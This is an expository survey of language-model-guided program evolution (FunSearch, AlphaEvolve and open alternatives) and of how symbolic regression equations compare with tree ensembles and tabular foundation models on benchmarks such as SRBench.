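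Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a small, fast code model from 2023, because they needed around a million samples for each result and cared more about speed than quality. To test whether they needed a language model, they replaced it with hand-written random mutations like those in ordinary genetic programming. They compared the two on admissible sets, which are collections of vectors that help to build large cap sets in high dimensions. Two of five runs with Codey reached the target of 3,003 vectors after generating about two million programs, while random mutation was still at least 240 vectors short after more than 50 million. The researchers also kept finding operations they had forgotten to include among the mutations, even though they had good solutions to imitate.

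The skeleton and the reuse of earlier programs mattered most. When the team removed either one, the search fell far behind.

### What the priority function does

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The winning function checks whether a point's second entry equals its eighth, its third equals its seventh, and its fourth equals its sixth. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call each match a reflection. The point (1,2,1,1,2,1,1,2) has three reflections, and (1,2,1,1,2,2,2,2) has one.

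When the researchers listed the 512 points in the order the program had added them, they saw that the first 128 contained no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four non-zero entries, and the last 128 had five. The program had taken half of the 256 possible points without zeros. From the reflections in the code, the researchers correctly guessed that these were exactly the ones with at least two reflections. Reflections only partly explained the other 384 points, so the researchers had to study the points themselves and add further conditions, including lists of the positions where non-zero entries may appear. This gave them a short explicit recipe that builds the whole set without any search.

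So the code gave them a clue but not an explanation. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* also includes a nine-line function that gives a cap set of 1,082 points in nine dimensions. It splits a point's nine entries into three groups of three, counts non-zero entries and matches within and between the groups, takes the remainders after division by 3, and adds them up with weights such as 27 and 9. For the point (1,0,2,0,0,1,2,2,0), the result is 64. Anyone can work this out by hand in a minute or two, so the function easily passes Lipton's test of simulatability. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why taking points in the order the function gives avoids lines so well.

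Luck played a large part in the eight-dimensional result, since only four of 140 runs found the set of 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a two-day run producing two million programs costs $800 to $1,400 and uses 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours. Their estimate is for admissible sets, but if the cap set runs cost about as much, all 140 together cost between $112,000 and $196,000.

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis calls the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted. He argues that the technique didn't look particularly promising compared with other uses of AI in mathematics, and that its contribution to the field was not unusually great. AlphaEvolve's later results weaken his argument about the technique's promise.

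### AlphaEvolve edits whole files

FunSearch needs a problem whose hard part can be written as one short function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) removed this limit. The user adds special comments to existing code to mark the blocks that may change, and the rest of the code serves as the skeleton. The blocks can be anywhere in a file and can contain several functions.

The model's prompt contains the current program, some earlier programs with their scores, and anything else the user provides, such as equations or research papers. It can also include the output of earlier tests. The model usually answers with edits instead of a full program. Each edit, or diff, contains a passage of the current code and its replacement. In one example, the model tries to improve an image classifier by replacing three blocks of a neural network with six and switching to a different training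 method, leaving the rest of the file unchanged.

The original AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster of its two models, to produce most of the candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute fewer but better suggestions. A model also proposes instructions for the prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these instructions in a separate database.

The evaluator first runs each new program on small, easy tests and moves on to harder ones only if the program does well, which weeds out weak candidates sooner. Because AlphaEvolve needs relatively few samples, it can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. The evaluator can also return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helped even when they cared about only one of the scores. They suggest that programs which excel in different ways give the model a wider range of ideas to draw on. A language model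 can supply one of the scores by grading a quality that is hard to define in code, such as simplicity. Users who want readable programs can therefore ask for them, although the grade reflects the model's assessment of simplicity.

The program database combines islands with MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by their features and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A short program stays in such a grid unless a better one of similar length turns up, much as PySR keeps the best equation of each size.

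| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code evolved | one function of up to 10–20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Languages | Python | any |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Models | small; larger ones brought no benefit | leading models; stronger ones do better |
| Feedback in the prompt | earlier programs, in order of score | earlier programs with scores, test output, written background |
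| Scores | one | several at once |
| Testing one candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many machines in parallel |

AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, but each sample comes from a larger model with a longer prompt and may need hours of testing, so the total computation doesn't fall by a factor of a thousand.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices, or tables of numbers, takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Each of the seven multiplies a combination of entries from one matrix by a combination from the other, for example (a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂). Adding and subtracting the resulting products gives the answer.

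Strassen's method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so the method needs 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications where the ordinary method needs 64. For 56 years nobody found a method of this kind that works for ordinary numbers with fewer than 49, although an earlier DeepMind system had reached 47 in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 multiplications of complex numbers. That is only 2% fewer, but the saving compounds as the method splits larger matrices into blocks. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of splitting cut the number of multiplications by about 10%.

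AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for this method, rather than writing the method down directly. A method with 48 multiplications amounts to a table of coefficients, which mathematicians call a decomposition. Each product needs 16 numbers to combine the entries of the first matrix, 16 for the second, and 16 to place the product in the answer, so the table has 2,304 numbers. The starting point was a standard program from Novikov and colleagues that takes random coefficients and gradually adjusts them until the products reproduce matrix multiplication.

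The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and scored it on the smallest number of products it reached and how often it got there. It also rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers, so any method that passed was exact rather than approximate. Over 15 successive mutations the program gained a different training method, smaller starting values, several sources of random noise, and a penalty that pulled the coefficients towards whole and half numbers.

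The readable program is therefore the search procedure, and the discovery is the decomposition it found. A specialist can follow how the program searches for coefficients, but the code does not explain why 48 products are enough. The decomposition can also be written as 48 lines of code, but checking each line would not reveal the reason either. Its great advantage is that anyone can verify it by algebra without trusting the program that found it.

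Novikov and colleagues also evolved search procedures for many of their other mathematical problems. They suspect that it works better to evolve programs that build the answer directly when solutions are very symmetric, as in the cap set work, and to evolve search procedures otherwise. For many problems, each new program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Early programs made large gains on poor answers, and later ones refined answers that were nearly finished. The final answer often came from several different programs run in turn, so no single program fully accounts for it.

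On a varied set of more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. In 11 dimensions, it fit 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size so that all of them touch it, one more than the previous record. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how mathematicians later used it on 67 problems.

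### AlphaEvolve in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, lists results well beyond mathematics. AlphaEvolve designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, which let researchers run molecular simulations on Google's Willow quantum processor. It cut extra disk writes in Google's Spanner database by 20% and proposed a circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. It also improved known bounds for the travelling salesman problem and for Ramsey numbers. An early version had already found a simple rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres.

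AlphaEvolve has also improved black-box models. In work on electricity grids, it helped raise the share of cases in which a neural network found workable solutions from 14% to over 88%. Engineers can read the code that AlphaEvolve evolves for such a project, but the network that makes the predictions remains opaque.

Google released AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. According to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), a customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The evaluator can run on the customer's own machines and sends back only scores. Runs vary widely in size. The retailer Coolblue cut the error of its sales forecasts by over 5% in 200 iterations. The payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its largest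 models.

A laboratory at Old Dominion University searched for programs that model how death rates rise with age, using about 500 evaluations. The search found the Kannisto model, a formula from the 1990s. The laboratory describes this as a rediscovery made without knowledge of the literature, but that claim is hard to accept because Gemini's training data very likely included this published formula.

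Setting up a problem can take much longer than running it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the paper that announced the system, states that the team prepared most of its mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and scores would steer the system towards valid solutions. Often they could not state what they wanted until they had seen early results that met the evaluator's criteria but did not solve the intended problem.

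### Simple searches do nearly as well

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but several open systems imitate it. OpenEvolve reproduces the general design, with islands and a MAP-Elites grid. ShinkaEvolve is designed to use fewer samples by rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones and learning which language models to call. One of its published runs took 150 rounds and cost about $12. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open system, which did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with the same budget, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine.

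Comparisons like these assume that the design of the search makes the difference. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested that assumption with two simple methods. Random sampling asks a model for many separate programs and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling asks for a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, and asks for another batch. Neither method uses scores to decide which programs the model sees. Random sampling has no settings of its own and sequential sampling has three, compared with dozens in ShinkaEvolve.

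Gideoni and colleagues ran all three methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with Gemini 2.5 models, the same instructions and a budget of $20 per problem. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine, and random sampling did so on four. The table shows five of the problems and includes AlphaEvolve for reference, although AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

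| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Heilbronn problem (smallest triangle among scattered points) | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
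| Uncertainty inequality (a bound in Fourier analysis) | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (a bound in analysis) | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |

Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, so luck may explain some of the smaller gaps. On the sphere problem, none of the three $20 searches came close to AlphaEvolve's 593, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing broad conclusions from the table.

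How a person posed the problem mattered more than the search method. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice on packing circles, but in only one of three with a bare description of the problem.

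The plain methods also did well on other kinds of task. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems in scheduling, routing and similar areas. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions.

Gideoni and colleagues also found a weakness that affects every method with a noisy evaluator. They used several systems to design procedures for solving competition mathematics with a small language model, whose answers vary between attempts. The winning procedures owed much of their success to lucky test runs, and their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer worked better than any of these procedures. Retesting the most promising candidates before choosing a winner largely solved the problem of selecting procedures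 that had been lucky.

These findings seem to contradict the FunSearch and AlphaEvolve developers' own tests, in which removing evolution made results much worse. Better language models probably explain part of the difference. Codey's first attempts were poor, so FunSearch had to build up good programs over many rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro often writes a strong program straight away. Sequential sampling also still shows the model its earlier programs. It did better than random sampling on four of the nine problems and worse on two, which suggests that seeing earlier programs helps even when nothing selects the best of them. Elaborate methods for choosing parents are harder to justify, at least in runs of a few hundred programs. Gideoni and colleagues expect the same at larger budgets, and point to Tsoukalas and colleagues, who found a very simple system competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving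 theorems when each experiment cost hundreds of dollars.

### Agents that experiment before they submit

In most of these systems, the model writes a program in one go and gets feedback on it only from the evaluator. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model experiment first. Each island has its own language model agent, which keeps a continuous record of its work. Before submitting a program, the agent can write and run up to ten small experiments, for instance to generate its own test cases and see where the current program fails. It cannot see the evaluator or the hidden test data.

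One of their tasks was to write a rule that decides which job a free machine should do next in a simulated factory. The score was job lateness relative to a published rule, so 1 means equally late and lower is better. Across three language models, AgenticEvolve averaged 0.82 to 0.85, OpenEvolve 0.91 to 0.98, and AgenticEvolve with the experiments switched off 0.93 to 0.98. Results on a bin packing task followed the same pattern. Without experiments, AgenticEvolve did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve on either task with any of the models, even though the two systems organise their searches differently. The improvement came from giving the model better information about its programs rather than from rearranging the search, which fits what Gideoni and colleagues found.

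The experiments made a run several times as expensive, but the average cost never exceeded $4.50. FunSearch's estimated cost of $800 to $1,400 was for a much harder problem, so the costs aren't directly comparable.

Peng and colleagues also tested AgenticEvolve on 12 synthetic symbolic regression problems from LLM-SRBench. It recovered the correct equation for 11, counting equations with negligible extra terms as correct, while LLM-SR recovered three and PySR one. Running all 12 problems cost $6.54 with AgenticEvolve and $111.34 with LLM-SR. The difference was mostly due to the long reasoning LLM-SR's model generated before each of its 12,000 answers. Each method ran only once on each problem, so the exact counts could easily change, though the gap between AgenticEvolve and the others is wide.

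A problem about population growth shows what the experiments add. The hidden equation was

growth rate = P × (a + bP + c sin ωt)

where P is the population and t is time. The usual fitting routine can find a, b and c easily once it knows the frequency ω, but when it has to find ω as well it settles on a wrong value. A search that relies on the routine will therefore reject the correct form, just as a search with poorly fitted constants could reject Newton's formula. AgenticEvolve's agents wrote a script that tried many frequencies in turn, and two of the three submitted the exact equation at their first attempt.

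Peng and colleagues used PySR's selection rule to pick one final equation from each search. For five of the 12 problems, AgenticEvolve had found the exact equation, but the rule chose a version with tiny, unnecessary terms. The data contained almost no noise, so the errors were already very small, and an extra term could presumably lower them enough for the rule's cut-off to exclude the exact equation.

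## Do searched equations predict worse than black-box models on tables of data?

Searched equations predict at least as well as black-box models on many tables of data, although people who want to predict something like the price of a house from its size and age often expect a black-box model to be more accurate. In a large 2021 test, the best searched equations matched or beat the leading black-box models of the time. However, about half of the datasets came from a single synthetic family, and black-box models for tables have improved a great deal since.

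### Why a good simple model may exist

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for interpretable models to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Her case is stronger if the interpretable models are just as accurate, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr explain why they often could be in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019). They argue that a large Rashomon set (the models in a class that are nearly as accurate as the best) probably includes a simple model.

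They measure the size of the set by the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in the class that belong to it. Suppose a class has 100,000 complex models, 1% of them are in the Rashomon set, and a smaller class is formed by drawing models from the large one at random. If 526 models are drawn, the chance of including at least one from the Rashomon set is over 99%. If only 0.1% of the models are in the set, 5,156 have to be drawn for the same chance.

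Once the smaller class includes such a model, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

training error of the best simple model ≤ true error of the best complex model + γ + b × √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

Here the true error is the average error on new data, γ is the margin that defines the Rashomon set, b is the largest possible error on one row, and n is the number of rows. With 1,000 rows, errors between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01, the last term is about 0.05. Searching only the simple class therefore adds little more than γ to the error.

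But readable equations are not a random sample of all models, and they could all be far from the good ones. Semenova and colleagues therefore prove another result that replaces the random draw with two conditions. Models that make similar predictions must have similar errors, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it. Equations can fail the second condition. For example, short formulas built from smooth operations reproduce sudden steps poorly. Some methods also restrict the form of their equations, and de França (2025) notes in *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization* that one such form could not express about half of the Feynman formulas.

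Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data. They suggest that a dataset's Rashomon set may be large if many different kinds of model predict the data about equally well. Noise is another indirect sign. In tests on 19 datasets, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* found that good models make up a larger share of simple model classes than of complex ones. It concludes that anyone who suspects noise in a dataset can expect simple models to do well.

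A search can still miss a good simple model. Symbolic regression is NP-hard, and so is finding the best sparse model of several other kinds, including decision trees and rule lists. Semenova and colleagues recommend first running several standard methods, which is much easier than searching for an interpretable model. If the methods all score about the same, that search is more likely to succeed.

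### The SRBench contest

SRBench allows a direct test. La Cava and colleagues ran 14 symbolic methods and seven standard machine learning methods on 122 datasets, which have between 47 and a million rows and cover subjects such as health, business and the environment. They call these "black-box" problems because the formula behind the data is not given, so the name has nothing to do with black-box models. (A separate track tests whether methods can recover known formulas.)

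Each method had ten trials on each dataset. In each trial it trained on a random 75% of the rows and predicted the rest. La Cava and colleagues scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the target that a model explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. A model that predicts worse than that scores below 0.

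The strongest standard methods were tree ensembles. A decision tree sorts rows with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a house is more than 50 years old, and makes one prediction for each final group. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. XGBoost and LightGBM use gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. A person can read a single small tree but can't follow hundreds of them together.

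The table shows where 14 of the 21 methods finished on accuracy.

| Place | Method | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operon | genetic programming that fits the constants of every candidate |
| 2 | SBP-GP | genetic programming that works backwards from the target to what each branch should output |
| 3 | FEAT | genetic programming that evolves several expressions and adds them with weights |
| 4 | EPLEX | genetic programming that chooses parents by their accuracy on random subsets of cases |
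| 5 | XGBoost | tree ensemble |
| 6 | LightGBM | tree ensemble |
| 7 | GP-GOMEA | genetic programming that learns which parts of an equation belong together |
| 8 | AdaBoost | tree ensemble |
| 9 | Random forest | tree ensemble |
| 15 | Deep symbolic regression | neural network that writes equations |
| 17 | gplearn | genetic programming in Koza's style |
| 18 | Multilayer perceptron | standard neural network |
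| 19 | Linear regression | weighted sum of the columns |
| 21 | AI Feynman | search for structure, then brute force |

Four of the top five methods were symbolic. Operon was significantly more accurate than every other method, and SBP-GP was also significantly more accurate than XGBoost. FEAT beat LightGBM but not XGBoost. The leading symbolic methods other than SBP-GP produced equations between ten and a thousand times smaller than the tree ensembles.

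AI Feynman finished last, behind linear regression. La Cava and colleagues suggest that few of these datasets have the symmetries AI Feynman looks for. For instance, there is no reason to expect house prices to depend on two columns only through their difference.

Results depend heavily on the search method. Operon and gplearn both evolve expression trees from similar operations, but Operon came first and gplearn came 17th. So on many of these datasets, an accurate equation existed that gplearn failed to find. Operon probably did better largely because it fits constants carefully.

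### Was the contest fair?

La Cava and colleagues tuned every method on the training data, but the symbolic methods were at a disadvantage in this tuning. Because the symbolic searches were so slow, the researchers allowed each method only six combinations of settings, compared with 450 for XGBoost and 270 for LightGBM.

The standard methods had disadvantages too. The 450 combinations of settings for XGBoost did not vary the depth of its trees, which practitioners usually tune. Those for the neural network covered its activation function and training method but not the number or width of its layers, so its 18th place is weak evidence of what neural networks can do. The symbolic methods could also test up to 500,000 candidates or run for 48 hours per training run. The experiments on the 122 datasets took 1.29 million processor-core hours in total. A wider range of settings for XGBoost might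 well have closed part of the gap.

### Half the datasets came from one family

The choice of data is a more serious problem. Of the 122 datasets, 62 are variants of a synthetic benchmark by the statistician Jerome Friedman, with different numbers of rows and columns and different noise levels. A nonlinear function generates the target in each, which suits a method that searches for functions.

La Cava and colleagues noticed this and analysed the Friedman datasets separately from the rest. The leading methods scored much the same on the other datasets but differed more on the Friedman ones. Most methods ranked similarly in both groups, but kernel ridge regression, a standard method that predicts from a row's similarity to the training rows, did poorly on the Friedman datasets and very well on the others. The benchmark's website now lets users view the results with or without the Friedman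 datasets.

De França repeated the analysis with several versions of his own symbolic method added, and counted how often each method finished in the top five. Operon did so on 88% of the Friedman datasets but only about 42% of the others. On the others, it was not among the 15 methods with the highest median R², although it was very close to them. The differences among those 15 were negligible, and their average ranks did not differ significantly. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) also concludes that the overall results may be biased in Operon's favour.

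Without the Friedman datasets, the claim that searched equations beat tree ensembles weakens to a rough tie. A tie is still useful to anyone who wants a readable model, because the equations are much smaller. Semenova and colleagues associate such ties with large Rashomon sets, in which many different kinds of model do about equally well.

### What a shorter equation costs

Symbolic methods produce equations of very different sizes. Three methods are on SRBench's Pareto front for accuracy and equation size. Of these, Operon is the most accurate and produces the largest equations. Deep symbolic regression produces some of the smallest equations in the benchmark but came 15th on accuracy, and GP-GOMEA is in between. At least with these methods, a user who insists on a very short equation gives up accuracy.

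Even Operon's equations are fairly long by the standards of physics. Its settings capped them at 25 or 50 symbols, compared with nine in Newton's formula, and the coefficients it attaches to variables can make them longer. SBP-GP's settings allowed up to 5,000 nodes, which helps explain why its models are the exception on size. A 50-symbol equation that predicts well may still be hard for people to follow.

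SRBench compares methods only with one another, so it cannot show whether a better equation of the same length exists. In *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, Fong and Motani (2025) searched exhaustively on 34 of the datasets and recorded the best R² at each length. If a method's ten-symbol equation scores below the best one recorded, the method missed a better equation. If it matches the best and still trails XGBoost, no equation of that length can match XGBoost, and the user needs a longer equation or a different kind of model. Exhaustive search is practical only for short equations, as the earlier count of possible trees showed. The results also depend partly on how the constants are fitted, because trying every form doesn't guarantee finding the best constants for each. Fong and Motani compared eight numerical methods for fitting them.

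On small datasets, a shorter equation can predict better. De França looked at 18 datasets with at most 1,000 cells (rows times columns). On a table of faculty salaries, the worst run of one version of his method had an R² of 1.0 on the training data but a negative R² on the test data, which means it predicted the test values worse than their mean would have. He then subtracted 0.01 from a candidate equation's score for each node, but only on small datasets like these. This penalty halved the median size of the equations in his single-objective method, which finished in the top five on 48% of the small datasets, compared with 35% for Operon. Some runs still had a negative R² with the penalty.

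### Newer symbolic methods

Tree ensembles have one clear advantage on everyday tables: they handle thresholds easily. One hospital triage score, for example, gives no points for a heart rate of 100, one point for 105 and two for 115. An equation made of smooth operations can only approximate these steps. Aldeia, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores*, designed a method called Brush to fix this. It lets an equation contain a split, which uses one sub-equation when a quantity is above a threshold and another when it is below. Brush picks the threshold that makes the target values within each side as similar as possible, then fits each sub-equation's constants using only the rows that reach it.

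On SRBench's 122 datasets, Brush ranked second for accuracy. Its equations were often smaller than Operon's, and it beat FEAT on both accuracy and size. It did this with one fixed group of settings, while the methods in the original benchmark could choose among several. In another test, Brush had to relearn two triage scores from the records of 10,000 emergency patients. It was at least as accurate as decision trees, random forests and other symbolic methods, and its models were simpler. But these scores follow published rules, so the experiment shows that Brush can recover a rule with thresholds, which is easier than predicting what will happen to a patient.

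*Random Symbolic Boosting* (Ortega, Muñoz Contreras and Trujillo, 2026) builds equations from small random formulas instead of evolving them. It generates a batch of formulas, finds the weighted sum of them that best fits the target, and then repeats the process on the remaining error. It came third overall on SRBench and first on the 60 datasets outside the Friedman family. Ortega and colleagues call these 60 "real-world", but by SRBench's count only 46 of the 122 datasets are, so 14 of the 60 must be synthetic. The method's overall accuracy was not significantly different from XGBoost's.

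The result is technically an equation, but it is too long for anyone to read. With 1,000 training rows and the largest setting, the method can add up more than 39,000 random formulas. In the benchmark, only AdaBoost and random forests produced larger models, and the method's models were not significantly different in size from XGBoost's. In a separate experiment on six datasets, Ortega and colleagues measured how shrinking the models affected accuracy. The version they chose for the benchmark had a median R² of 0.970 with 53,600 nodes, while the smallest version that used the same stopping rule had a median R² of 0.948 with 18,900 nodes. They name model size as the method's clearest limitation. The method's success therefore shows that formulas can compete with tree ensembles, but it does little to show that readable formulas can.

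The method did less well at classification, where the task is to predict a category instead of a number. Against 31 other methods, it ranked 11th on problems with two categories, behind XGBoost and LightGBM, and 13th on problems with more than two.

Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026), in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment*, report stronger results with equations of modest size. Their system, RASR, is a neural network that reads a table and writes equations for it. Earlier networks of this kind did worse than genetic programming on real, noisy data, and Otte and colleagues attribute this to training on clean tables of simple random numbers. They trained RASR on about 62 million synthetic tables that look more like real ones, with related columns, noise in most of the targets, and often some columns unrelated to the target.

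In a further stage of training, RASR wrote 128 equations for each table. It fitted each equation's constants on some of the rows, tested the equation on the rest, and rewarded the network for accuracy minus a penalty for size. Otte and colleagues trained three versions with different penalties. On the black-box track of the updated SRBench, the version with the lightest penalty had the best average rank for accuracy of all the methods tested. All three versions were on the Pareto front, along with only two other methods. The network is a black box, but the user can make predictions with the equation alone.

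### PySR among interpretable models

PySR was not among the 14 symbolic methods in the 2021 contest. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared PySR with eight other interpretable regression methods on 137 datasets. The others included linear regression, decision trees and explainable boosting machines, which fit a separate curve for each column and add the curves up. PySR and explainable boosting machines predicted best, and the ranking was fairly consistent across datasets.

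Billa and colleagues also measured what they call an "interpretability tax" in computing time. Methods that try to keep their models small took significantly longer to train. Symbolic regression took so much computation that they included only one such method, PySR, which they chose because it had balanced accuracy and interpretability well in earlier benchmarks.

None of the nine methods was a tree ensemble or a standard neural network, so the study shows that PySR is a strong choice among interpretable models but not how it compares with black boxes. The data may also be less realistic than Billa and colleagues intended. They set out to remove synthetic datasets from a public collection of 271 regression datasets. But that collection includes the 62 Friedman variants and the 130 formula-based problems from SRBench's other track, so at most 79 of its datasets are not synthetic. By these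 counts, at least 58 of the 137 datasets they used are still synthetic.

### The new black-box models

The black-box models in the 2021 contest are no longer the best available. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of synthetic tables. They take a new table's training rows as input and make predictions with no further training. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), these models now frequently beat gradient-boosted trees on small and medium-sized datasets. Matching XGBoost is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2021 that an equation predicts as well as the best black-box models.

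*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares PySR with TabPFN v2.5 on artificial, noise-free tables made from 100 school-level word problems. One typical rule gives the final cost of an item as price × (1 − discount) × (1 + tax), so an item priced at $125 with a 20% discount and 8% tax costs $108. Each method saw 102 rows and had to predict the answers for 26 more, and a prediction counted as correct only if it was right to the nearest whole number. The 26 rows were a random sample in one test and the rows with the largest answers in the other, so nearly all the correct answers in the second test were higher than any in the training data.

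| Method | Correct, random rows | Correct, largest answers | Median R², largest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |

XGBoost fails on the largest answers because a tree ensemble of this kind cannot predict a value above the highest one in its training data. TabPFN can predict higher values and follows the trend reasonably well, but it rarely gets the exact number. Giving it 16 times as much data hardly changed its score on these rows. PySR did far better because the right formula, once found, works for large values as well as small ones.

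On random rows, TabPFN's median R² was 0.999, which is good enough for most users. But a model can have a high R² and still get few answers exactly right. If the answers have a variance of 10,000 and a model's predictions are always one too high, its R² is 0.9999 even though every prediction is wrong. PySR's advantage on random rows therefore matters for a pricing rule or a tax calculation, where being off by one is an error, but hardly matters for an estimate of next month's sales.

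These tables also suit PySR, since a short arithmetic rule generated most of them and no noise obscures it. When Cheng and colleagues used harder problems from a mathematics competition, PySR got only 15.7% of the largest answers right, compared with 10.4% for always predicting the highest training value. On noisy tables with no exact rule behind them, such as hospital records or house prices, TabPFN's close approximations may well be more accurate than any equation PySR can find.

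## What is lost when a program replaces a neural network?

Programs can do tasks that don't suit a single equation, such as assigning work to computers or predicting an animal's next choice. On several such tasks, evolved programs have matched neural networks or come close. They do worse when a task has many inputs, and simplifying a program until people can follow it usually makes it somewhat less accurate too. No short program can replace a neural network for images or language.

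### Seven lines in Google's data centres

Google uses a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are still idle, and those processors are then wasted. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to look for an assignment rule that wastes less.

The rule they found is a function of seven lines. For each machine that could run a job, let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

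score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. Suppose a job needs two processors and 8 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 2.5 processors, 80 GB | 0.8 | 0.1 | −9.0 |

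The third machine scores worst because the job would leave it with half a processor and 72 GB of memory, most of which would probably go unused. The two ratios add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so they penalise lopsided assignments. The first two terms favour emptier machines, which is less obvious because many packing methods fill the fullest container first. An engineer can work all this out by hand, but can't tell from the formula why it suits Google's mix of jobs.

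AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google already used and scored each candidate in a simulator, using past records of jobs and machines. The new rule beat the old one on recent data the search had not used, and Google then introduced it everywhere. The new rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and by May 2025 it had been running for more than a year, according to the announcement by Novikov and colleagues. It can't assign a job to an unsuitable machine, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already approved.

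The comparison with a neural network is much less well documented. The alternative was deep reinforcement learning, in which a network would learn to assign jobs by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. But they give no scores for a network, and the 0.7% gain is relative to the earlier rule.

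Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AI for science, described the choice differently in a Sequoia Capital interview, *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*. He said that with a typical reinforcement learning agent "you might get better results" on this kind of problem, but nobody would know how to debug it when something broke. Engineers would therefore rather have code they can read. Kohli was speaking generally, so this doesn't strictly contradict the paper, but every figure and statement about the scheduler comes from its developer. The case is good evidence that engineers value readable code, but weak evidence that the code outperforms a network.

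### Counting instead of training

*EVIL* (Berghaus, 2026) reports the kind of scores that are missing for the scheduler. Berghaus used OpenEvolve, the open imitation of AlphaEvolve, to evolve short Python programs for three tasks: predicting the next events in a sequence, estimating how quickly a system switches between states, and filling gaps in time series. The programs could use only NumPy, a standard library for arithmetic on arrays. Each search ran for 100 iterations, took a few minutes and cost less than $1 in fees for the language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

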